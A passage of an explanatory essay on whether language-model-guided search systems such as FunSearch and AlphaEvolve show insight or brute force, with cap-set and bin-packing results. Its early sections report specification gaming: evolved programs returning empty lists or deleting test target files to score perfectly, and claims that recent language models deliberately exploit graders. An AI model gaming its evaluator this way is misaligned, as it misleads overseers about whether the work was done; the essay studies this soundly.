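# Insight and brute force in language-model-guided search

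## What the question is: search, insight and specification gaming

In language-model-guided search, a language model proposes candidate solutions to a problem and an automatic check selects which to keep. The candidates may be programs, mathematical constructions or suspected software flaws, and a single run may go through a few hundred to several million of them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that search for mathematical constructions and algorithms, are well-known examples.

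When such a system finds something that people had missed, the model may have learned enough in training to guide the search toward it. The system may also have tried so many things that one of them was likely to work. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed, and about whether it makes sense to say that the system understands what it has found. They disagree more sharply when the system has found a way to cheat the check. Some observers see ingenuity in such cases, while others think that one of a great many guesses happened to exploit a flaw in the check.

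### The parts of the search

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes for each token (a word or a fragment of one) the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To produce text, a computer picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can lead to a different answer each time. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. A model trained on program code assigns high probability to the kind of program that people write and almost none to random strings of symbols. Its learned prior is the set of probabilities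 it assigns to possible answers before it receives any feedback on the problem.

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers in as few steps as possible. The language model, called the proposer, receives a description of the task and writes a program. A second program, the evaluator, runs this candidate on a hundred test lists, checks whether the output is in order, counts the steps and returns a score. Candidates with good scores go into an archive. For the next round, the software puts two or three archived programs and their scores into the prompt and asks the model for a better one. After thousands of rounds, the user takes the best program from the archive. Nobody needs to read the candidates in between, and the score depends only on what a candidate does when it runs, regardless of how the proposer arrived at it.

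A loop of this kind, which shows the model its earlier programs, is an evolutionary program search. Independent sampling is simpler. The software sends the same prompt every time, gives no feedback and keeps the best answer. Blind search uses no language model, and new candidates come from changes made without using knowledge of the problem, such as random mutations of old candidates.

If draws are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then n draws contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, a thousand draws succeed 63% of the time and three thousand draws 95% of the time. When p is one in a million, a thousand draws succeed 0.1% of the time, and it takes about three million to reach 95%. What the model has learned affects p, while the computing budget affects n. Someone who knows only that the system succeeded cannot tell whether p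 or n was large. An archive makes this even harder to tell, because the prompt changes from round to round and p changes with it.

Insight in the ordinary sense is a different idea from a large p. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs that each sum to 101 has seen the structure of the problem without trying many candidate answers. The arithmetic does not settle whether a large p ever amounts to insight in this sense.

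### Specification gaming before language models

The evaluator in the sorting example checks that the output is in order, but not that it contains the input numbers. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, and in very few steps.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking, and a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator is called an evaluator exploit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and "specification gaming" for what they do in deployment, whereas Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat the two terms as equivalent. The narrower usage fits search loops badly,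 because a loop can optimise strongly for a score without training the model.

The empty list is a real case from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Digital evolution, as engineers usually use it, is blind search with selection. Software copies candidates, alters the copies at random and breeds from those that do best on a fitness function, the field's name for the evaluator's score. GenProg uses this method to repair faulty programs, and its fitness function counts the tests that a repaired program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as correctly sorted. In other experiments, the tests compared a program's output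 with target outputs in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken got perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted the target files, and with the files missing, the test function gave full marks to that candidate and its peers.

In work from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cables that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long run because the problem was hard, but nearly perfect solutions turned up almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. In the simulator, numbers too large for the computer's memory overflowed to zero. A controller that applied an enormous force, which would have been disastrous on a real carrier, was therefore sometimes scored as applying none and given a perfect score for gentleness.

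In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, hoping for limbs or snake-like motion. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is fast. His score was flawed, whereas Feldt's case involved a bug. Dharna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between flawed scores, which designers must redefine, and badly constrained environments, which designers must repair, but they call the boundary fuzzy because scores and environments together specify the task.

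These stories show that blind search can find exploits, but not how often it does, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and then picked the best from 90 submissions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites a more systematic study, in which researchers built imperfect reward functions by hand for a range of environments, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The same paper illustrates how more optimisation can make the result worse. In a typical case of reward hacking, the true reward rises at first and then falls, while the proxy, the score that stands in for it, keeps rising.

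### Creativity, ingenuity or only search

The researchers who collected these cases describe them generously. Lehman and colleagues put "creativity" in the title of their 2018 collection, and Krakovna and colleagues write of the "ingenuity and power of algorithms". Both terms are more modest than they sound. Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which requires only that an invention be original and effective, explicitly to avoid a philosophical quagmire. They also grant that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. Their definition depends only on the product, so a process that understands nothing can meet it. Krakovna and colleagues similarly use "ingenuity" to mean finding a way to do exactly what the designers literally asked for.

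The deflationary reading holds that even this vocabulary misleads, and that specification gaming is only search. Written out as an argument it runs as follows:

1. An optimiser finds whatever scores well, and that includes holes in the evaluator.
2. It needs no grasp of the task in order to find them.
3. So an exploit tells us about the evaluator and the amount of search, and not about the system's ability to devise strategies.

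Several writers hold parts of this deflationary reading. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) claims that optimisers find whatever scores well. It observes that a verifier cannot distinguish an honestly derived answer from one taken from a stolen answer key, and that the model "is still just applying optimization pressure". Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports the claim that no understanding is needed, writing that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident". A forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, similarly describes past reward hacks as usually accidents of random exploration. But Rogero and the forum post both confine the point to older systems. They mainly argue that recent language models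 reason about how graders will score them and exploit the grader on purpose, which is close to the opposite of the deflationary reading.

Krakovna and colleagues blame gaming on the misspecified task rather than on any flaw in the learning algorithm. This is close to the deflationary reading, on which an exploit carries no information about what found it. But they also say that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, and if so, an exploit does carry some information about what found it. A defender of the deflationary reading can answer that "very good" here just means more search, or more efficient search, and that answer seems right for blind evolution.

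The mathematician Terence Tao uses "general cleverness" to mean the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised means, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*. These means may be random, rely on raw computing power or draw on training data, and he thinks they can work well when strict tests filter out the errors. Tao does not call this "intelligence", but he counts learned material among the means, so he is not attributing the successes to search alone. Course slides from the University of Illinois list "clever Hans" as another term for reward hacking, a label that implies the deflationary reading. It refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the people around him. The comparison is less dismissive than it sounds, because Hans was very good at reading people even though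 he could not add.

None of these writers makes the whole argument for present-day systems, so the three steps above are a reconstruction. It would be unfair to attribute them to any one person.

The argument is weakest where it draws its conclusion. If an optimiser can find an exploit without understanding the task, then finding an exploit does not prove understanding. It does not follow that understanding was absent, just as the existence of lucky guesses does not show that everyone who answers correctly was guessing. To reach that conclusion, the argument must also assume that a discovery comes from either insight or search but not both, so that showing that a search took place rules out insight.

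For digital evolution the assumption is harmless, because we know where the candidates came from. Random mutation uses no information about the task, and what it finds depends heavily on how much of the search space (the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows) each kind of solution occupies. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots to drive towards a light. They expected the textbook solution, a smooth approach with delicate steering corrections, but many of the robots spun towards the light in eccentric loops. Analysis showed that spinning occupied an extremely large part of the search space and the textbook solution a tiny part, so the result can be explained without a strategist.

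Spinning, though, was a legitimate solution, and in some respects a more robust one than the textbook's. The deflationary argument applies equally to spinning and to the empty list, so anyone who defends it consistently must accept that it covers successes as well as cheats. Krakovna and colleagues place both on a spectrum, with a robot arm that flips a Lego brick instead of stacking it at one end and Move 37, which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, at the other. They know of no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver of DeepMind agrees that the process is search but calls it creative, because he sees self-play, in which the program tries out strategies against itself and keeps what works, as millions of very small discoveries that build on one another.

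### Why hybrids make the assumption doubtful

Language-model-guided search (a "hybrid" for short) replaces evolution's random mutation with a proposer that has a learned prior. It still makes a large number of attempts and selects among them, but the proposer uses some information about the problem to generate candidates.

An early experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference. The researchers took a short program that adds four binary digits and returns the remainder on division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it. The first four were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a division by three instead of two. They then compared conventional random mutation with a small language model of 300 million parameters, trained on changes programmers had made to code on GitHub. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single step.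 The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, as expected when several independent changes must all be right at once, and with five bugs it produced no working program in 100,000 trials. The language model could repair all five. Its success rate held up when the bugs were all misnamed variables and dropped only when the division bug was added.

Random mutation also had many attempts, so the number of attempts cannot explain that result. Something the model had learned made the coordinated change far more probable. This may not be insight, because misnamed variables are among the most common programming mistakes, and a model that has learned from many corrections of them could reproduce the pattern without understanding what the program is for.

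In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues put a model of this sort inside an evolutionary loop to write Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots, a domain absent from the model's original training. Starting from simple hand-written designs, the loop produced hundreds of thousands of working examples. The researchers maintain that neither conventional evolution nor the language model alone could have produced anything close. If they are right, even a robot that walks can't be credited to the model or the search alone, and there is no reason to expect credit to be easier to assign when a hybrid's best candidate is an evaluator exploit, as sometimes happens. A defender of the deflationary reading can still reply that the learned prior may be only a store of other people's solutions, which shortens the search without changing its nature. Assessing that reply requires a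 way to distinguish insight from well-informed search.

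## Conceptual arguments: how insight and search can be told apart

### Search measured in bits

Bits give a common scale for p, the chance that a single draw succeeds, and n, the number of draws. Each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so it takes log₂(1/p) bits to single out a target that one draw hits with probability p.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a blind search writes a working program with probability 10⁻¹² per attempt, and a language model does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The blind search has to make up 39.9 bits by trying things. The model's learned prior raises the chance of success by a factor of 10⁸, which is worth 26.6 bits, and sampling has to supply the other 13.3:

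log₂(1/p_blind) = log₂(p_model / p_blind) + log₂(1/p_model)

39.9 ≈ 26.6 + 13.3

Ten thousand samples contribute log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits and give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the evaluator checks a thousand candidates a second, the model-guided search reaches that chance of success in ten seconds, while the blind search needs about 32 years.

Measured in bits, the prior supplied two thirds of the information needed to find the answer here, and sampling supplied one third. A better model with p = 10⁻² would need only a hundred samples, and one with p close to 1 would need a single sample. There is no point on this scale where search stops and something else begins, so a well-informed searcher differs from an ignorant one only in degree. This is a problem for the assumption that a discovery is either insight or search. It does not show that the well-informed searcher has insight,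 since a program that had stored the answer would also need only one sample.

The figure of 10⁻¹² is open to challenge because there is no single natural way to define blind search. A generator of random characters would almost never write a working program. One that follows the grammar of the programming language would do better, and one that makes random edits to a nearly correct program would do better still. With the same model, solution and 13.3 bits of sampling, changing the blind reference to 10⁻⁶ would lower the prior's share in the example from two thirds to one third, and changing it to 10⁻³⁰ would raise the share to 87%.

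Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the solution, does not avoid the choice of a reference, because it depends on the programming language. There is also no general procedure for computing it. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, the mathematician Asvin G. grants that it limits how easily a search with a fixed prior can find something, but objects that it ignores how good concepts supply better priors. The reference cancels out when two real systems are compared, so a model with p = 10⁻² is 6.6 bits ahead of one with p = 10⁻⁴ whatever blind search would have done.

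The calculation also leaves out the evaluator's contribution. Suppose a working program differs from a faulty one by four changes, each of which a random edit makes with probability one in a thousand. Making all four at once has probability 10⁻¹². If the evaluator rewards each correct change and the search keeps it, blind search finds all four in about 4,000 tries or fewer on average. In Lehman, Jain and colleagues' bug-repair experiment, both methods had to make every repair in a single step, so random mutation could not build on partial repairs. The result is therefore little evidence of how far random mutation would lag behind under an evaluator that gave partial credit.

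### Discovery as guided search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest problem-solving programs, made guided search the centre of their theory of intelligence. In their account, a problem consists of a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. A hybrid's evaluator and proposer fit these two roles fairly well. Heuristic search uses information about the problem to choose the next candidate.

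The equation AX + B = CX + D can be solved by trying numbers until one fits. It can also be solved by subtracting CX and B from both sides and then dividing by A − C, so that each step removes a visible difference between the equation and the form "X = something". Newell and Simon counted the algebra as search too, but search without wrong turns. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, which depends instead on how well the generator exploits the structure of the problem. A chess master who looks at a hundred positions and a program that looks at a million are both searching, but the master recognises patterns that make most of the search unnecessary. On this view, insight would be a high degree of selectivity, and the bits that come from the prior would roughly measure it.

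A generator can be selective only if the problem has structure it can exploit. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no generator could beat chance. The related no-free-lunch theorems show that all optimisation algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The language model's 26.6 bits in the example therefore depend on a match between the problem and the text the model learned from.

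The psychologist Donald Campbell went further than Newell and Simon. According to Cziko, in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, Campbell held that every genuine increase in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, which means producing unproven candidates and keeping those that work. Whether this extends the deflationary reading to people depends largely on the word "blind". In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) points out that Campbell never equated blind with random, and admits to having made that mistake himself in earlier work. A systematic scan of a grid is blind in Campbell's sense but not random. Campbell later tried to replace the word with "unjustified", meaning that whoever produces a candidate does not yet have good grounds for thinking it will work.

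Simonton turns this into a calculation with three quantities, each between 0 and 1. For a given idea, p is the probability that it comes to mind at the outset, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. He then defines

creativity: c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness: s = p × u × v

An idea is blind to the extent that v is low. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula has p = u = v = 1, so the step is perfectly sighted and not creative. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both sightedness and creativity, so it is partly guided and partly blind. The definitions also separate expertise from a lucky guess. In both cases the idea comes readily to mind and works, but only the expert knew beforehand that it would.

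This shows a limit of the calculation in bits, which uses only the probability of producing a solution. A log of samples and scores shows how often a model proposes something that works, but not whether the model had any basis for expecting it to work. Simonton's conclusion that creativity requires blindness is less useful as evidence because it follows directly from his definitions of creativity and blindness, and he concedes that it can look like a tautology.

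Campbell's theory also offers a reply to anyone who stresses the learned prior. According to *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which draws on Campbell, the knowledge that guides a search is itself the product of earlier trial and error. A language model's prior would then be a store of other people's trials, as the defender of the deflationary reading suspected. But if that makes the model's discoveries "only search", then the discoveries of a mathematician who has read the literature are "only search" for the same reason, and the word "only" doesn't distinguish the two. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, present variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to cases where one thing comes to fit another. Such a general explanation doesn't rule out insight, which may be one of the ways good variations arise.

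Gabora (2013) rejects Campbell's theory as an account of human creativity. Her example is Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the standards by which he judged the next, so in her view it makes no sense to treat them as competing candidates. The objection has some force against Campbell, but much less against a description of hybrids as variation and selection, because the evaluator in the usual hybrid applies the same test to every candidate throughout the search.

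### Insight as a new representation

Another tradition locates insight in how a solver represents the problem. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920, saw some of them pause in front of an out-of-reach banana and then carry out a complete solution without hesitation. He thought they had reorganised what they perceived, for example by coming to see a stick as a tool for raking in the fruit. He also gave a human example, in which a rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the solver must find the length of the diagonal joining the other two corners. The answer is the circle's radius, which the solver can see immediately after drawing the other diagonal, because that diagonal is a radius and the two diagonals of a rectangle are equal.

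The mutilated chessboard is the standard example in mathematics. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Someone who starts placing dominoes may fit 30, leaving two squares uncovered, and feel close to success. Each failure rules out one arrangement and gives almost no information about the rest. For comparison, there are more than 12 million ways to cover the full board.

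The alternative is to count the squares of each colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no covering exists. The argument takes a few lines and involves no trial placements.

The calculation in bits does not help here if the candidates are placements of dominoes. No placement covers the board, so p is zero however many samples are drawn. Trying every arrangement would prove that the task is impossible, but no arrangement explains why.

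Asvin G. builds his account of mathematical discovery on examples of this sort. He defines a concept as anything that reshapes the landscape a solver has to search, and he distinguishes two forms. An implicit concept keeps the same moves but changes their priority, as when a chess player senses danger and examines some replies before others. An explicit concept adds moves. When Leonhard Euler considered whether a walk could cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, he stopped trying routes and counted the bridges at each piece of land, which was a new move because a search over routes doesn't include it. A walker who passes through a place uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the start and the end of the walk can have an odd number. All four pieces of land had an odd number, so no such walk exists.

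Insight in the strong sense would then mean creating an explicit concept while working on the problem that needs it. Asvin G. thinks current systems cannot do this. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept its learned preferences fixed throughout a game and changed them only in training between games. He claims that language models likewise keep their concepts fixed during any one episode of reasoning.

The claim about language models is too strong if taken literally, because the text a model works from changes during an episode even though its weights stay fixed. A model working on the chessboard problem can write a named function that assigns a colour to each square, and call it in every later step. The model can then count the squares of each colour in one step, and the new text changes the probabilities of everything it writes afterwards. In evolutionary program search, the definition can outlast the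 episode, because the search may store the program in its archive and include it in later prompts.

Asvin G. could answer that colouring is an old idea that appears many times in models' training data. He says that concepts someone once had to invent become implicit tools for those who learn them later, and a model that writes down a colouring function may just be spelling out such a tool. Euler, by contrast, developed his concept from failures on the problem he was trying to solve. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer follows from the model's internal numbers being fixed. Records of actual runs are needed to find out whether new definitions appear in response to failure and whether later steps rely on them.

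The distinction between reordering moves and adding them is also less firm than the examples suggest. In formal mathematics a definition is an abbreviation, so anyone can replace the defined term with what it stands for and the proof will still be valid, though it may become enormously longer. The colouring argument could therefore always have been written in basic proof steps, and the concept made it short enough to find. Likewise, a language model can already output the colouring argument, because it assigns that text some probability, however small. Whether a concept adds a move therefore depends on which moves one takes as basic, much as the number of bits depends on the blind reference. The distinction is sharpest when the search space is narrowly defined. For example, a program that can only place dominoes cannot output a colouring argument, but one that can write arbitrary code might.

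Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, also describes insight as restructuring. He adds that a solver cannot tell whether each step brings the solution closer, and that every attempt is wrong until the right structure appears. If he is right, a score for partial success can mislead. A search that rewards covered squares will cover 60 of the damaged chessboard's 62 squares and get no further. Many problems given to hybrids allow useful partial scores, and there a steadily rising score is evidence of good search more than of insight in Roitblat's sense.

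Roitblat borrows an image from Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which someone groping for a diamond in a huge dark room gives up and starts looking for the light switch. He maintains that current models can grope or look for the switch but cannot change from one to the other unless their designers have built in both. He also holds that they can only report insights that people have already published. His best argument for caution is the logical point that success on a test does not reveal the method, since a system may pass by a general method or by one that works only for that test. This is a good reason not to infer insight from a correct answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model retrieved a published solution either.

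Even if insight is restructuring, the solver still has to find the new representation. Köhler wondered why anyone would draw the second diagonal before knowing what it would achieve. Cziko suggests that the brain may produce one reorganisation after another until it recognises one that works. Knowledge of geometry narrows the options, but the solver cannot know in advance which will succeed. Newell and Simon made a similar point about the chessboard problem, where the solver may still be searching, but through ways of representing the board instead of placements of dominoes.

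This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks insight involves no search, but the two kinds of search are still different. Someone who tries a dozen ways of describing the board and finds the colouring can draw a conclusion about a larger board, while someone who has exhausted millions of placements cannot. Insight and search are therefore compatible, and the important question about a hybrid system is whether it searches over descriptions of a problem or over candidate solutions.

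### AlphaGo as a precursor

AlphaGo combined a learned prior with search before language models did. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) examines AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists who study animals often define insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error". Halina identifies two capacities that researchers regularly treat as critical to insight. One is mental scenario building, which means trying out actions mentally before taking them. The other is domain-general understanding, which means knowledge of properties such as rigidity and weight that carries over from one kind of situation to another.

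Go has about 250 possible moves in a typical position, far too many for exhaustive search more than a few moves ahead. AlphaGo narrowed them down with a policy network, which assigned a probability to each move. Its developers trained this network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted 56% of expert moves in games it had not seen. They then had it play millions of games against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. During a game, Monte Carlo tree search simulated continuations. It concentrated on moves that the policy network favoured, but also tried some that it had rarely explored. AlphaGo then played the move that the simulations had visited most often.

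These numbers give a rough estimate of how much the prior helped. A random guess among 250 moves would match the expert's move 0.4% of the time. The network matched it 56% of the time, which is 140 times as often, or a gain of about 7 bits per move, although the expert's move is not always the best one. Without any tree search, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. Much of AlphaGo's skill therefore came from what it had learned, and search improved it further.

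Halina counts AlphaGo's tree search as a form of mental scenario building because AlphaGo could examine a move and reject it without playing it. The deflationary reading instead treats search as a reason to deny insight. The two readings conflict partly because of the phrase "without trial and error". Animal psychologists use "trial" to mean an attempt in the world, but AlphaGo's simulations took place inside the program. The boundary is harder to draw for a hybrid system. Ten thousand rejected programs resemble ten thousand imagined moves if the evaluator is part of the system, but they are ten thousand errors if it is part of the system's environment. The concept of insight doesn't determine which description is right, so a count of attempts is not enough on its own to show whether the system has insight.

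AlphaGo lacked the other capacity. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points, and human players adapt to this quickly. AlphaGo could not play such variants successfully, because its networks had learned only the standard game on a 19-by-19 board. Halina concludes that it lacked the kind of insight found in animals. She still credits it with what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity, which means changing the space in which people think about a problem. Her reason is that professionals revised long-held beliefs about Go after seeing AlphaGo's games. Her claim is about the effect on human players, so it is compatible with Asvin G.'s view that AlphaGo only reordered the moves of a fixed game.

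Those games also show that prior knowledge can make good solutions harder to find. Go players used to learn that "the second line is the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo found a strong sequence of moves along that line. Psychologists use the term functional fixedness when familiar uses of an object make it hard to think of new ones. If blind search gives an unusual solution probability 10⁻¹² and a trained proposer gives it 10⁻¹⁵, training has made the proposer 1,000 times less likely to suggest it, a loss of about 10 bits in the earlier terms. Language models have learned from what people wrote, so they may well have this problem where people were systematically wrong.

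### Four tests

These accounts disagree about what insight is, but they suggest four things to look for in a hybrid's results.

1. **Fewer attempts than blind search.** With the same evaluator and the same search space, the hybrid reaches a solution in far fewer attempts than a search without learned knowledge.
2. **A changed representation.** The solution describes the problem in new terms, and those terms allow steps that were unavailable or hopelessly unlikely before.
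3. **Transfer to new cases.** The method works on problems that neither the search nor the model's training contained.
4. **An account of why the solution works.** Someone, ideally the system itself, can give reasons that are correct and that go beyond the observation that it passed.

The number of attempts is the easiest criterion to measure but has the weakest connection to insight. Needing far fewer attempts than blind search shows that the model's prior contains relevant information, but not whether the model understands the problem or remembers the answer. Blind search should also receive the same partial scores as the model, because otherwise the measured advantage will include help from the evaluator.

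A changed representation is closer to what Köhler, Asvin G. and Roitblat mean by insight, but if the researchers recast the problem before the search began, the credit is theirs. A new term in a program counts only if later steps depend on it, because a model can wrap old code in a new function without making anything easier.

Testing for transfer to new cases is the best protection against mistaking memory for insight, provided the cases really are new. In 2002 a crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She had almost no experience with such material, so the feat looked like clear evidence of insight. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species normally make hooked tools. A language model's training data raise the same problem on a much larger scale. AlphaGo's developers met a simpler version when they trained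 its value network on many positions from the same games. The network memorised the outcomes and did badly on games it had not seen.

Transferring an argument to new cases also requires knowing where it no longer applies. Roitblat says that the colouring argument settles larger chessboards immediately, which is true when the sides are even and opposite corners are missing. But a board with equal numbers of black and white squares can still be impossible to cover. If we remove a corner's two neighbours and two squares of the corner's own colour elsewhere, the colours balance but no domino can cover the corner. Someone who understands the argument knows that it can prove a covering impossible but not that one exists.

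An account of why a solution works is the most demanding of the four, and a solution can be correct without one. Asvin G. imagines a 10,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in which a computer has checked every line but no reader finds a reusable idea. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem was partly like this. They reduced the problem to 1,482 configurations by argument, and a computer took over a thousand hours to check them. Many mathematicians accepted the result but felt that something was missing.

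With language models the difficulty is often the opposite, because they readily produce explanations, even for things they found by chance. Whether a correct explanation amounts to understanding depends on the philosophical theory of understanding one holds, but we can assess the explanation's quality without settling that. A good explanation of the colouring argument predicts that the argument will not work on the board with the stranded corner, and anyone can check this by looking at the board.

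## Discoveries reported by the systems' builders

### How FunSearch finds cap sets

A cap set in dimension n is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of three in every position. In dimension 2 there are nine possible lists, and the largest cap set contains four of them. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 possible lists, and far too many collections of them to try them all.

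In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024) applied FunSearch to this problem. The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that sorts the lists by priority and goes through them in order, adding each one that keeps the collection valid. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Because the skeleton checks validity, any function that runs properly produces a valid cap set, and the function's score is the size of that set. The starting function gives every list the same priority.

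In each round, the software copies two earlier priority functions from the archive into the prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the lower-scoring one first. It then adds the opening line of version 2. Codey, a Google code model with no extra training on the problem, writes the body of that function. The evaluator discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and the rest go into the archive.

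The archive is divided into separate populations, called islands, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over all of it. To build the next prompt, the software picks an island at random and chooses programs from it, favouring short ones with high scores. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in dimension 8, where the previous record was 496. It matched the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 7. Some of the new set's properties closely resemble those of the Hill cap, a construction from 1973 that is optimal in dimension 6.

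Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that their results took about a million samples, but only 4 of their 140 runs in dimension 8 found a cap set of size 512. If every run used that many, FunSearch wrote some 35 million functions for each success, and anyone repeating the experiment would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The researchers believe the model makes little use of the problem's context, and they describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

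### A symmetry that people noticed

A related search shows more clearly where the ideas came from. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ for some constant C, and mathematicians raise the lower bound on C by finding admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found one, called I(12,7), that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program that built it and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. When they restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller search space, the bound rose to 2.2202. This is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756.

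This change of representation made new steps possible, so it meets the second test of insight. People stated the symmetry and rebuilt the search around it, but FunSearch contributed more than a typical solution found by chance. Three of its five runs found a full-sized I(12,7), and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. In the researchers' explanation, symmetric sets have short descriptions, FunSearch favours short programs, and a model trained on human code tends to write regular code. This bias towards structure is useful, and part of it came from the archive's preference for short programs.

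FunSearch's results on bin packing test whether an evolved rule transfers to longer inputs. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The standard best-fit rule picks the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a rule on sequences of 5,000 items. When the researchers tried it on 100,000 items, it used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The item sizes came from the same distribution, so the new cases were only longer. FunSearch's rules generally use the tightest bin only when the fit is very close, which avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. This is a good explanation, but it came from people reading the code rather than from FunSearch.

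### What FunSearch achieves without its parts

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. The task was to find the symmetric admissible set I(15,10), which has 3,003 members. The complete system succeeded in two of five runs. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or with the same starting prompt every time, which amounts to independent sampling. StarCoder, a freely available code model, also failed in all five runs, though its sets were large enough to improve on the older bound on C.

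The most informative ablation replaced the language model with random mutation and kept everything else. The researchers tuned the mutations in the hope of making some of FunSearch's best programs reachable, which gave the random search help it would not normally have. After more than 50 million programs, random mutation's best set was still at least 240 members short of complete, while Codey, the language model, needed about two million programs to produce a complete set. Both methods used the same evaluator and skeleton, so this is good evidence that the learned prior reduced the number of attempts needed.

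Random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. Their comparison with a conventional solver supports this explanation. The solver worked directly on the members of the set, with 1,024 copies running in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Of five admissible sets of increasing size, it found only the smallest, while FunSearch found the four smallest without added constraints. Part of FunSearch's advantage comes from people's choice to search over short programs instead of long lists.

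### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps this loop but loosens most of its restrictions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). FunSearch evolves one function of at most 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The prompt contains the current program, several earlier programs with their scores, and any equations, instructions or papers the user adds.

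The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The software applies them, and the evaluator tries the new program on easy cases before spending time on hard ones. The archive combines islands with a method for keeping good programs of different kinds. The edits come from two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and supplies many candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower and occasionally supplies better ones.

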